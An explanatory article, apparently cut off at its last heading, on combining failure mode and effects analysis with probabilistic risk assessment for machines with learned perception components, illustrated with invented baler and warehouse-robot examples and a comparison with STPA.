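# Combining failure mode and effects analysis with probabilistic risk assessment for systems that contain learned models

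## What the two methods do, and what failure means for a learned model

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) are safety engineering methods. In an FMEA, engineers go through a system part by part and record in a table how each part can fail, why, and with what effects. In a PRA, they work out which sequences of events end in harm, how often to expect each one, and how bad the harm would be. Both methods were developed around hardware such as valves, pumps and wiring. Many machines now also contain learned components, such as a camera system that recognises pedestrians. A learned component consists of a model trained on data and the processing around that model. Some engineers combine FMEA with PRA for such machines, hoping to catch hazards (system states that can lead to harm) that either method alone would miss.

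In an invented example with round numbers, a conveyor belt at a recycling plant feeds cardboard into a baler, a machine that presses it into blocks. About once in five years, a worker falls onto the belt. Two detectors monitor the belt for this. One is a camera with an image model trained to recognise people, and the other is a reader that picks up radio tags in the workers' clothes. Either can signal a relay, an electrical switch, to cut the motor's power. If the belt keeps running, a colleague may still reach an emergency button, which cuts the power through a separate circuit.

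### Failure mode and effects analysis

The US military issued its first procedure for FMEA in 1949. By the early 1960s contractors of NASA, the American space agency, were using variants of it, and Ford took it up in the 1970s after the trouble with its Pinto model. A later military version, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), is still in wide use in military and space work, although the Pentagon cancelled it in 1998. Its worksheet has ten headings, one of which (the failure's effects) splits into three. The analyst fills in one line for each failure mode, meaning one specific way in which a part doesn't do what it should. A line for the baler's relay, turned on its side, might look like this:

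| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identification number | 4.2.1 |
| Item | Stop relay |
| Function | Cuts power to the belt motor when either detector signals a person |
| Failure mode and cause | Contacts stay closed on a stop signal, because heavy switching has welded them together |
| Operating phase | Belt running |
| Local effect | Relay keeps conducting |
| Next higher effect | Motor keeps turning |
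| End effect | Belt carries a person into the baler |
| Detection method | None while the belt runs; yearly test |
| Compensating provisions | Emergency button on a separate circuit |
| Severity | I (catastrophic) |
| Remarks | Test more often, or fit a second relay in series |

The standard lists prompts for the analyst to try on every output, so that the failure mode is recorded more specifically than "breaks". The prompts ask whether the item could operate too early, fail to operate on time, operate only intermittently, fail to stop when it should, lose its output partway, or give a degraded output. For the camera, the first prompt identifies a failure other than missing a person, in which the camera reports somebody on an empty belt and stops the plant unnecessarily. The analyst rates severity by the worst potential consequence, using four categories from I (death, or loss of the whole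 system) to IV (an unscheduled repair). The 1980 standard excludes software, so an analyst following it would have covered the relay and the camera's lens but not the image model.

In the car industry and in quality management, analysts commonly also score each failure mode. They rate its severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, where a 10 for detection means that nobody can detect the problem in advance (Wheeler 2011, *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*). They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number (RPN) and address the failure mode with the highest RPN first.

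The stuck relay, which can kill somebody, might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 6 for detection, which multiply to 120. A tag reader that stops the belt for no reason wastes only a few minutes' work, but it would also get 120 if it scored 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 5 for detection.

The scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank failures but don't measure the distances between them. If each step on the occurrence scale stands for ten times as many failures, then moving from 2 to 4 means a hundred times as many, but the RPN only doubles. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* (2005) criticizes this misuse of ordinal numbers and makes three further complaints. First, 88% of the whole numbers from 1 to 1000 can never occur as RPNs, and the next value below 1000 is 900. Second, very different failures can have the same RPN,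 as the relay and the tag reader do. Third, the effect of a one-point change varies widely. Raising the occurrence score from 1 to 2 adds 100 to the RPN when both other scores are 10, but adds 1 when both are 1. In 2019, a joint handbook from American and German car-industry bodies replaced the RPN with an "action priority" rating.

Where failure data exist, the 1980 standard offers a better-founded ranking. The analyst multiplies four quantities:

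criticality = β × α × λ × t

λ is the part's failure rate, α the share of its failures that take this particular form, t the operating time, and β the probability that the failure, once it has happened, leads to the loss in question. Say that relays of this type fail once in a million hours, that 55% of those failures leave the contacts closed, and that the belt runs 4,000 hours a year. The value of β is the analyst's judgement. A stuck relay goes unnoticed for half a year on average, until the yearly test. Workers fall onto the belt 0.2 times a year, and the colleague is too late half the time. That makes β = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the criticality comes to about 0.00011 deaths a year. Twice that number would mean twice the deaths, which nobody can claim for an RPN.

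### Probabilistic risk assessment

Analysts use PRA to try to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences are. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the set of answers, written as triplets (s, l, x), where s is a scenario, l its likelihood and x its consequence. The paper extends this definition to include uncertainty and completeness, which matter because analysts rarely know the likelihoods exactly and can never be sure they have thought of every scenario.

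The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes the steps in its *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). Analysts name the outcome they want to prevent, list the initiating events that could lead to it, and estimate how often each one happens. For each initiating event, they find the combinations of failures that would let it cause that outcome, add up the probabilities of those combinations, and multiply the sum by the event's frequency.

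Two kinds of diagram do most of the work. An event tree starts from one initiating event and splits at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure. At the baler the initiating event is a worker's fall onto the belt, 0.2 times a year. Suppose that the automatic stop fails with probability 0.0015 and that the colleague is too late with probability 0.5. The tree then has three paths:

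| Automatic stop | Colleague's button | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Belt stops at once | 0.2 × 0.9985 = 0.1997 |
| Fails | In time | Belt stops late | 0.2 × 0.0015 × 0.5 = 0.00015 |
| Fails | Too late | Person enters the baler | 0.2 × 0.0015 × 0.5 = 0.00015 |

The third row is a triplet in Kaplan and Garrick's sense: a scenario, a likelihood of 0.00015 a year (once in about 6,700 years) and a death. The 0.5 for the colleague is the sort of figure that specialists in human reliability estimate from training, procedures and the conditions on the day. The 0.0015 comes from the other diagram, a fault tree, which breaks one unwanted event (the "top event") down into the lower-level failures that could bring it about:

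```
Belt is not stopped automatically (top event)        0.0015
└─ OR
   ├─ Relay fails to cut the power                   0.001
   └─ AND                                            0.0005
      ├─ Camera's detector misses the person         0.01
      └─ Tag reader fails                            0.05
```

An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate does so only if all of them occur. The three failures at the ends of the branches are basic events, and each needs a probability. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of independent events, so the two detectors fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. An OR gate adds probabilities, as long as they are small enough for the overlap to be negligible, which here gives 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015.

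A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is needed. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {relay} and {camera, tag reader}. The combination {relay, camera} is also a cut set, but it is not minimal because the relay failure alone leaves the belt running. A minimal cut set with one member identifies a part whose failure alone causes the top event.

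The weak step in this arithmetic is the multiplication at the AND gate, because it assumes that the camera and the tag reader fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose instead that one power supply feeds both, that a detector without power sends no signal, and that the supply is dead one time in a thousand. The tree then has a third minimal cut set, {power supply}, and the top event's probability rises from 0.0015 to 0.0025. When several components fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure, and PRA analysts look for such causes with particular care. Event trees can also go wrong if they treat linked failures as independent. If the emergency button worked through the same relay as the detectors, it would fail whenever the relay had stuck, and the frequency of deaths would be 0.2 × (0.001 + 0.0005 × 0.5) = 0.00025 a year instead of 0.00015.

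Nuclear PRAs have three levels. At Level 1, analysts estimate how often the reactor core is damaged; at Level 2, how much radioactive material then escapes and how fast; and at Level 3, the resulting harm to health and economic loss. The uncertainty grows with each level, since Level 3 depends on factors such as wind direction. Analysts therefore report each outcome's frequency as a distribution, which they can obtain by running the calculation many times with varied inputs (the Monte Carlo method).

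Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Boeing was applying it to civil aircraft by about 1966, and in 1970 the US Federal Aviation Administration added failure-probability criteria to its airworthiness rules. The NRC developed its first PRAs of power plants in the 1970s, and the nuclear industry adopted the method after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early estimate of the Apollo programme's chance of success was so low that the agency gave up on quantitative risk analysis and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods. It returned to PRA only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

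### Forwards from a part, backwards from a harm

In an FMEA, the analyst assumes that a part fails and traces the effects up to the whole system. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the unwanted event and works back to combinations of causes, which is why the NRC's *Fault tree handbook* of 1981 classes the method as deductive.

The two methods treat the baler's two detectors differently. Under the 1980 standard, the analyst traces the effects of each failure as if it were the only one in the system. A blind camera or a dead tag reader then does no harm, because the other detector still stops the belt, so both rows of the worksheet look mild. Yet the two failures together are a minimal cut set and account for a third of the deaths in the event tree. The relay accounts for the other two thirds. For the relay, the FMEA's criticality number (0.00011 a year) agrees with the PRA's figure (0.2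 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0001) apart from rounding, because a relay failure is dangerous even if nothing else fails.

The Department of Defense saw this problem, and its standard makes exceptions for particular parts. If no operator can notice a failure, the analyst must also consider a second one. For a safety device, the analyst must also assume the condition that the device guards against. But a system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and no team will go through them line by line.

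Fault trees also have a gap, because somebody has to name the top event before the analysis can begin. The baler's tree has no branch for needless stops. If these stops annoy the staff so much that they switch the camera off, the tree is missing an ordinary route to an accident. A careful FMEA of the camera would have identified needless stops at the first prompt. For this reason, analysts usually connect the two methods by entering failure modes from the FMEA in the fault tree as basic events.

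### The failure probability of a learned component

Each basic event in the fault tree needs a probability. For the relay, this is the probability that its contacts weld, which happens unpredictably but can be estimated from records of many similar relays. The image model has no physical part that fails in this way. Aviation engineers have traditionally assigned failure probabilities only to hardware and relied on a rigorous development process for software. What, then, could the image model's 0.01 in the fault tree mean?

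Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a definition that fits into a fault tree. It applies to a model that no longer learns once it is in service. Such a model is a fixed function: the same picture always produces the same answer, whether right or wrong. The chance lies in which pictures arrive. Engineers describe that chance by an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use. The failure probability is then the total probability of all the inputs that the model gets wrong:

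P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x), summed over every possible input x

P(x) is the probability of input x under the operational profile, and w(x) is 1 if the model's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The definition does not require randomness inside the model, so it applies even if, as some engineers argue, errors of this kind are not random failures.

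Suppose the baler's camera could produce only three different images of a person on the belt, and the model gets one of them wrong. The plant later starts accepting loose cardboard, which lies deeper on the belt and more often covers anyone who falls into it.

| Picture | Model's answer | P(x) before | P(x) after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, in a reflective vest | Person (right) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
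| Lying down, in dark clothes | Person (right) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Half buried in cardboard | Empty belt (wrong) | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| **P(failure)** | | **0.01** | **0.10** |

Before the change the sum is 0 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.01. Afterwards it is 0.10. The model itself has not changed, and running the old test pictures through it again would give the same results. In the fault tree, the probability that both detectors fail is now 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005. This raises the probability of the top event from 0.0015 to 0.006, and the expected frequency of deaths quadruples from 0.00015 to 0.0006 a year.

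The model's failure on the rarest picture is realistic. The National Academies explain in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by favoring accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, so error rates rise when rare cases become more common. Their example is a medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients. They also list other sources of error, including gaps in the training data, mislabeled data, and accidental correlations. One system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. An input unlike anything in the training data, called an out-of-distribution input, causes a further difficulty for the sum, because an analyst may not have thought of it and so may have given it no probability.

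Pai counts every wrong answer as a failure, but the fault tree's basic event at the baler is only that the detector misses a person who is there. The profile must therefore cover only the moments when somebody is on the belt. Nearly every picture the camera takes in a year shows an empty belt, so if the profile included them all, a model that always answered "empty" would have a failure probability close to zero while missing every fall. The result is also a probability per input, not per unit of time, so the analyst still needs the 0.2 falls a year from the event tree to calculate deaths per year.

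The model's fixed answer to a given picture also affects redundancy. Suppose the plant replaced the tag reader with a second camera running a copy of the same model. If both cameras deliver the same picture, the copies are either both right or both wrong, so they fail together with probability 0.01. Multiplying their failure probabilities at the AND gate would give 0.0001, which is a hundred times too low. This is a common-cause failure in which the shared cause is the model.

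For a system that picks its answers partly at random, as chatbots usually do, w(x) becomes the probability of a wrong answer to x, and the rest of the formula stays the same. If a model keeps learning in service, its set of wrong answers changes over time, so any single figure goes out of date. Even with a fixed model, nobody can list every picture a camera will take, so engineers have to estimate the sum from tests on a sample, and the estimate holds only for the operational profile the sample came from.

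## A warehouse robot: the combined analysis step by step

Once engineers have added failure modes from the FMEA to the fault trees, they calculate which combinations matter most and take those back to the FMEA for redesign. A second example, invented along with all its figures, applies this loop to a mobile robot that carries boxes through a warehouse where people also walk. The robot has a camera with a learned person detector and a separate lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) that triggers an emergency stop.

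The camera half of the design resembles a system for warehouse robots described in *Vision-Based Human Awareness Estimation for Enhanced Safety and Efficiency of AMRs* (2026). That system finds people in ordinary colour video, estimates where they are, and judges from their head direction whether they have noticed the robot. Its designers tested it in a simulated warehouse with a virtual person.

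### Operating conditions, losses and layout

The team first names the loss it wants to prevent. NASA advises analysts to specify both what happens in the top event and when, so "collision" is too vague. The team chooses "the robot strikes a person who has stepped into its path while it is driving itself". The team analyzes needless stops in a separate fault tree.

The team then writes down the operating conditions. The robot drives indoors, under artificial light, on dry concrete. Somebody steps into its path 1,000 times a year. Staff occasionally sweep an aisle with dry brooms, and the robot keeps driving through the dust. This dust is the most important fact in the analysis, and the team would miss it if they copied "clean indoor air" from a sales brochure. The National Academies describe a more systematic approach, in which engineers divide the operating conditions into an exhaustive catalogue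 of scenarios. They consider a warehouse fairly predictable compared with a road.

The layout has two channels:

```
Camera → person detector (learned) → navigation computer → motors slow the robot
Lidar  → safety relay              → spring brakes       → emergency stop
```

The channels share no electronics. Springs close the brakes and an electric current holds them open, so a flat battery stops the robot. A human operator supervises it from a desk and can take it out of service. Both channels act through the same wheels, so a patch of oil could defeat both, but the example leaves oil out. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* reminds analysts to note every such assumption, because one assumption can change the risk estimate greatly.

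### The FMEA rows

A shortened worksheet for the robot might look like this:

| Part | Failure mode | Cause | Effect if everything else works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Picture too hazy to show a person | Dust in the air | Robot doesn't slow down; lidar stops it |
| Detector | Overlooks a person in a clear picture | Posture or clothing rare in the training data | Robot doesn't slow down; lidar stops it |
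| Detector | Reports a person in an empty aisle | Reflection that resembles a person | Needless stop |
| Lidar | Doesn't register a person in range | Dust in the air scatters the beam | None; detector slows the robot |
| Lidar | Sends no stop signal | Electronic fault | None; detector slows the robot |
| Brakes | Stop the robot too late | Worn linings | None; detector slows the robot |
| Operator | Leaves the robot running during sweeping | No rule against it | Robot drives through dust |

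As with the baler's two detectors, no single failure looks catastrophic.

The team's definition of failure determines whether dust appears in the table. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort the faults of cameras, lidars and radars into five groups by origin: hardware, environmental, calibration, software, and "synergistic" faults that arise from several causes together. A team could use this list as prompts for its FMEA. But Possenti and colleagues point out that environmental interference is not a fault under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctioning electronics. A dusty camera hasn't broken, so the problem falls under ISO 21448, which covers the limits of equipment that works as designed. An FMEA team that used only the ISO 26262 definition would leave out both dust rows, and with them the main result of this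 example.

*Assessing the Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Safety* (Berezutskyi, 2025) includes an FMEA row much like the robot's. It analyses an accident at a food packaging line in which a worker reached into the area of a mechanical arm during maintenance without stopping the line. The AI system did not detect the worker, and the arm injured the worker's hand. "Failure to detect worker presence" scores 9 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives a risk priority number (RPN) of 270, the highest in the table. The proposed remedies are more training data and additional sensors, including a lidar. The warehouse robot already has a lidar, and an RPN does not show how often the camera and lidar would fail together.

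### From rows to basic events

The fault tree needs one basic event for each way in which a channel can fail, and several rows of the FMEA may lead to the same one. The team therefore merges failure modes that have the same effect on the channel:

| Failure modes in the FMEA | Basic event | Probability per encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy picture; person overlooked | Detector misses the person | 0.01 |
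| Person not registered; no stop signal | Lidar triggers no stop | 0.0009 |
| Late braking | Brakes stop the robot too late | 0.0001 |
| Person reported in an empty aisle | None (goes to the tree for needless stops) | |
| Robot left running during sweeping | None so far | |

The tree follows from the layout:

```
Robot strikes the person                      0.00001
└─ AND
   ├─ Detector misses the person              0.01
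   └─ Lidar stop fails                        0.001
      └─ OR
         ├─ Lidar triggers no stop            0.0009
         └─ Brakes stop the robot too late    0.0001
```

The event tree starts with a person stepping into the path, then branches on the detector and on the lidar stop. If the two are independent, the last path has a frequency of

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 collisions a year,

or one in a century.

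Each of these probabilities needs evidence and a margin of error. Suppose the team staged 2,000 encounters with the usual mix of people and conditions, and the detector missed 20. The best estimate is 1%, but a true rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 1.5% could plausibly have produced that count. Analysts therefore enter a distribution rather than a single value. NASA uses the beta distribution for this kind of probability. It is a curve between 0 and 1, and two numbers, such as its 5th and 95th percentiles, are enough to determine it. NASA also warns that the uncertainty from borrowing data can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty. This could be true of a lidar failure rate borrowed from tests in a spotless factory hall.

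Testing the whole robot directly would take far too long. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive how many trials without a failure, N, it takes to show that a failure probability is below p:

N ≥ −ln(α) / p

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system that is too dangerous. With α at 5%, the team would need about 300,000 encounters without a collision, or 300 years of the robot's work, to show that it hits fewer than one person in 100,000. Testing the detector and the lidar stop separately, against failure probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 respectively, takes only about 4,000 encounters, even with a stricter α of 2.5% for each. This reduction in testing is one of the attractions of redundancy, but it is valid only if the two channels fail independently.

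### The search for shared causes

To check for independence, the team can sort the FMEA by cause instead of by part. Dust then appears as a cause of failure for both the camera and the lidar, and the operator's row shows how the robot ends up driving through it.

NASA recommends a common rule of thumb, which is to add a common-cause failure wherever a design relies on identical active components for redundancy. Its training slides give the example of two valves of similar design in the same environment. This rule would not have led the team to add a common-cause failure for the camera and lidar, because they work on different principles.

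The team now stages encounters in dust. The detector misses 30 people out of 100, and the lidar stop fails 5 times out of 100. Sweeping records suggest that dust is present in 1% of encounters. The overall averages are the same as before, so both channels must do slightly better than average in clear air:

- Detector: 0.01 = 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × a, which gives a ≈ 0.0071
- Lidar stop: 0.001 = 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × b, which gives b ≈ 0.0005

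In an event tree, the probability at each branch depends on everything that has already happened along that path. The team can therefore put dust ahead of the two channels as a branch of its own:

| Air | Detector | Lidar stop | Outcome | Times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Sees the person | Not needed | Robot slows down | 983 |
| Clear | Misses the person | Works | Emergency stop | 7.0 |
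| Clear | Misses the person | Fails | Collision | 0.0035 |
| Dusty | Sees the person | Not needed | Robot slows down | 7.0 |
| Dusty | Misses the person | Works | Emergency stop | 2.85 |
| Dusty | Misses the person | Fails | Collision | 0.15 |

The expected number of collisions is now about 0.15 a year, 15 times the first estimate. Dust accounts for 30% of the detector's misses and half of the lidar stop's failures, but about 98% of the collisions. This would be hard to detect from the warehouse's logs, because the first calculation predicts 10.0 emergency stops a year and the second predicts 9.8.

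Gottschalk and colleagues set out the algebra behind the gap:

P(both fail) = P(detector fails) × P(lidar stop fails) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. For the robot it is about 0.00014, while the product is 0.00001. The correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the two always fail together, is less than 0.05. When failures are rare, a correlation that would look negligible in most statistical work is enough to make a safety calculation badly wrong.

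Redundant learned models can have much higher correlations. Gottschalk and colleagues trained neural networks to classify small images from academic datasets, and varied the training data, architecture and starting weights to make the networks as different as possible. Their errors still had a correlation close to 0.60. At that correlation, two detectors that each miss 1% of people would both miss the same person in about 0.6% of encounters, against 0.01% if they were independent. A special training method reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of the same object worked better, but not well enough to achieve the full reduction in test data that independence would allow. These were toy problems, so the 0.60 is weak evidence about a real camera paired with a real lidar, but it is a reason not to assume zero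 correlation.

The robot's estimate of 0.15 collisions a year is also rough. Thirty misses in 100 runs are compatible with a true miss rate of about 0.22 to 0.38, and five lidar failures in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.02 to 0.10. If the share of dusty encounters could also be half or double the estimate, collisions in dust plausibly range from 0.05 to 0.45 a year, and even the low end is five times the first answer.

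For dusty encounters, the tree still multiplies the failure probabilities of the two channels. This treats the failures as independent, although a thick cloud is worse for both channels than a thin one. In the worst case, the detector would miss every time the lidar stop failed in dust, and there would be 0.5 collisions a year. The team can measure how often the two fail together by recording both channels during the same staged runs.

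### Ranking, redesign and retraining

Analysts rank the contributors by changing one at a time and recalculating the top event's probability. NASA calls the drop if a given failure never happens "risk reduction worth", and the rise if it is certain to happen "risk achievement worth". The robot would have 0.0036 collisions a year without dust and 15 in permanent dust. NASA reports that in many past fault trees, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability.

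The same recalculation lets the team compare possible changes to the robot:

| Change | Collisions a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.154 |
| Detector never misses anyone in clear air | 0.150 |
| Detector misses 10% of people in dust instead of 30% | 0.054 |
| A dust sensor stops the robot in 9 dusty encounters out of 10 | 0.019 |

Training the detector on more ordinary pictures, the obvious way to improve it, barely helps here. Training on dusty pictures helps, but to bring the total back down to 0.01 with the same lidar, the detector could miss at most 1.3% of people in dust. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also derives a requirement for the learned component from a safety target for the whole system. The robot's detector probably can't meet its requirement, because training doesn't help if the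 person isn't visible in the image. The National Academies distinguish errors caused by imperfect learning from errors caused by an ambiguous picture, and they name dust storms as a source of ambiguity.

The team chooses the dust sensor, which therefore needs its own FMEA rows. It could clog and report clean air, or it could report dust too readily and end up switched off, like the baler's camera. The team should not save money by using a second learned model to estimate the dust from the person detector's camera images. The National Academies caution that a monitor for departures from the operating conditions will make its own errors if it relies on a learned component, and this one would depend on the same hazy images as the detector.

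NASA's handbook contains a similar loop, also with hypothetical numbers, for a container that has to bring samples back to Earth without leaking. The target for the failure probability is one in ten million. One rubber seal fails with probability 0.001, so three identical seals appear to give one in a billion. But if 10% of seal failures have a cause that affects all three, the figure is one in ten thousand, a thousand times the target. The designers replace some of the rubber with metal, set the remaining seals at different angles, and add a fused plug against dust, which lowers the probability to one in 100,000. Adding tape to keep debris away lowers it to one in a million, which is still ten times the target, so they continue. Each step depends on knowledge of how seals fail, which the analysts could not have got from the arithmetic alone.

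Retraining the robot's detector means repeating the analysis. Suppose the team retrains it on a year of new pictures, nearly all of them taken in clear air. The average miss rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, but the miss rate in dust rises from 30% to 50%. Even with the dust sensor in place, expected collisions rise from 0.019 to 0.027 a year. For this reason, the National Academies want engineers to verify a learned component separately in every scenario, and they suggest training methods that penalise errors more heavily in the dangerous ones. The team would also need to review the FMEA, since the new model may make mistakes that the old one did not, such as taking an upright broom for a person. The warehouse can also change between retrainings. Dong and colleagues propose monitoring and re-estimating the key parameters throughout a system's use, which for the robot would include the share of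 encounters that happen in dust.

### What the combination covers

The robot shows why engineers expect the combined analysis to cover more hazards. The FMEA treated each sensor separately and listed dust as a minor problem for both the camera and the lidar. The first fault tree could combine failures, but it left out dust and gave a reassuring 0.01. Analysts had to identify dust as a problem while studying a single sensor, then calculate its effect on both sensors at once. In its requirements for PRAs, NASA considers the method most useful for this type of scenario, in which events that seem minor on their own combine into something severe. NASA's handbook adds that analysts generally need to reason both forwards and backwards to get a complete set of accident sequences.

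A good PRA analyst might well have found the dust without the FMEA. The handbook lists moisture, contamination and other harsh environments among the typical common causes, and a NASA overview of PRA includes environmental conditions among the events that analysts should look for. The FMEA gives the analyst a reason to look at dust in particular and describes what it does to each sensor.

An FMEA team could have found the dangerous combinations without the PRA by using a double failure matrix, a table in which analysts enter the effect of every pair of failures. NASA considers this feasible only for systems with few redundant components, but the robot is small enough. Two failure modes blind the detector and three disable the lidar stop, and pairing one of each gives six combinations that end in a collision. All six would get the same severity rating, so the team would have no grounds for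 tackling dust before worn brakes.

So the coverage argument holds for the methods as most teams practise them, and less strictly for what experts could achieve with each. The example's numbers were also chosen to show the effect, so how often it occurs in real systems would have to be measured.

| Method | What it finds at the robot |
|---|---|
| FMEA alone | Dust in front of the camera; dust in front of the lidar; worn brakes; needless stops |
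| PRA alone | A collision requires both channels to fail; 0.01 a year if they are independent |
| Only the two together | Dust defeats both channels and accounts for about 98% of collisions |
| Neither, as a rule | Wrong requirement: the specification mentions only people who are standing, and the detector overlooks someone kneeling at a low shelf. Misuse: workers ride on the robot. Hazard without a failure: the robot stops correctly, but in front of a fire exit |

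Both methods miss the problems in the bottom row because they start from something that fails. A detector that meets its specification hasn't failed, however bad the specification is. Teams sometimes put such problems into an FMEA, especially with hindsight. Berezutskyi includes a design error (nobody had connected the AI system to the emergency stop), but that analysis came after the worker's injury. Engineers have developed other methods for hazards that don't involve a failure.

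### How information gets lost between the table and the trees

The first fault tree was wrong, although the FMEA contained everything the team needed. The team had merged the hazy picture and the overlooked person into one basic event, "detector misses the person", which left out dust as a cause. The two failures have the same effect, but only the hazy picture shares a cause, dust, with the lidar's failure.

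Following NASA's rule on detail would have prevented this. The rule is that analysts should develop a fault tree down to the level at which failure data exist or the level that includes the dependencies between systems, whichever is more detailed. The tree stopped at the detector because test data existed for it as a whole, but the dependency was one level further down.

If the FMEA is too coarse, the tree can't recover the missing detail. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) contains a risk table for a mobile robot in which "excess dust on the robot" is a single row. The effect is "robot fails", and the remedy is to remove the robot and clean it when it is covered with dust. That may be enough for maintenance, but a PRA analyst would need to know which sensors the dust affects and whether the failed robot stops or keeps driving without usable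 sensor data.

Names can hide a dependency too. NASA often builds a basic event's identifier from the component type, its number and the failure mode, as in MOV-1233-FTO for a motor-operated valve that fails to open. If the team applied this scheme mechanically, dust would get one name under the camera and another under the lidar. The software would treat these as two unrelated events and return the original 0.01 a year, even though dust now appears in the tree. Dust needs the same identifier wherever it appears in the tree, as NASA requires for a human error that disables several components.

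Another mistake is to read the FMEA's scores as probabilities. In Berezutskyi's table, the failure to detect a worker has an occurrence score of 6 out of 10, based on expert judgement. If an analyst entered that as 0.6 and gave the lidar stop a 0.4 on the same basis, the result would be 240 people hit a year. That figure is so implausible that it would probably do no harm. Misreading the detection score is more dangerous because the error is harder to spot. A 5 in that column seems to rate how well the camera detects people, but, as in any RPN, it rates how hard the defect is to notice in advance. Scores can be useful in a PRA if the company has defined each one as a range of frequencies, say between one in 1,000 and one in 100. The analyst can then start with that range as a wide distribution and narrow it with test data.

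Teams can also count the same safeguard twice. Suppose the robot's lidar has a built-in check that stops the robot when dust weakens its signal. The FMEA lists the check among the lidar's controls, and the team measured the 5% failure rate in dust with the check switched on. An analyst who doesn't know this might add the check to the event tree as a third safeguard that fails one time in ten. The calculated rate of collisions in dust would then fall from 0.15 to 0.015 a year, although the robot would be no safer. Teams can avoid this error by recording, next to every probability, which safeguards were active during the measurement.

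## Collision avoidance and image generation: what comparisons of methods find

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is designed to find hazards that don't involve a failure, such as the warehouse robot correctly stopping in front of a fire exit. Its developers say it also finds everything the older methods find, which would make it a better complement to an FMEA than a PRA is. An independent comparison on a car's braking system found the methods much more evenly matched.

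### Accidents in which every part works

In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a crosswind on a wet runway. Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft, are dangerous in the air, so the software kept them locked until sensors indicated a landing, based on the load on the landing gear (at least 6.3 tons on each main strut) and the speed of the wheels (at least 72 knots). The aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels skidded over the water instead of spinning up. The reversers stayed locked for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 51 were seriously hurt. Thomas (2018), whose slides give these figures, stresses that the software did what its designers intended. Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

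In STPA, analysts treat safety as a matter of control. They first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, such as an aircraft that can't stop on the runway. Then they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back. At Warsaw, the software controlled the reversers and the sensors on the landing gear supplied the feedback. Next, the analysts go through the commands one at a time and consider four ways in which each could be unsafe. For the command "unlock the reversers", the result might look like this:

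| The command is | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not given | Software keeps the reversers locked on the runway |
| Given when it shouldn't be | Software unlocks the reversers in the air |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Software unlocks the reversers with too little runway left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Software locks the reversers again while the aircraft is still fast |

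Finally, the analysts look for reasons each unsafe action might happen. Possible reasons include a broken part and a wrong process model, meaning the controller's picture of the thing it controls. The Warsaw software treated the aircraft as airborne when it was on the ground, although the sensors measured the load and wheel speed correctly. An analyst who found this scenario in advance could have written a new requirement for landings in crosswind and rain.

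An FMEA team might also have listed "reversers deploy too late", since the 1980 military standard has a prompt for it. The team would then have looked for a faulty part that could cause the delay, such as a jammed actuator or a failed load sensor, but those parts worked at Warsaw.

The distinction is not always this clear. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) also discusses the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe whose leg sensors gave a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The handbook presents this as an accident without a component failure, because engineers expected the false signals but left them out of the software requirements. Yet an FMEA analyst who asked whether the touchdown sensor could signal too early would have found the same problem. Thomas (2024) draws the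 accident as a control loop and notes that such a diagram works with or without a component failure, which is perhaps a better argument for STPA.

The warehouse robot's specification left out people kneeling. An STPA analyst would start from the collision and ask when it is unsafe for the robot not to slow down, regardless of what the specification says. This question could expose the omission, but only if the analyst thought of people kneeling.

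### The blind spot in a combined analysis

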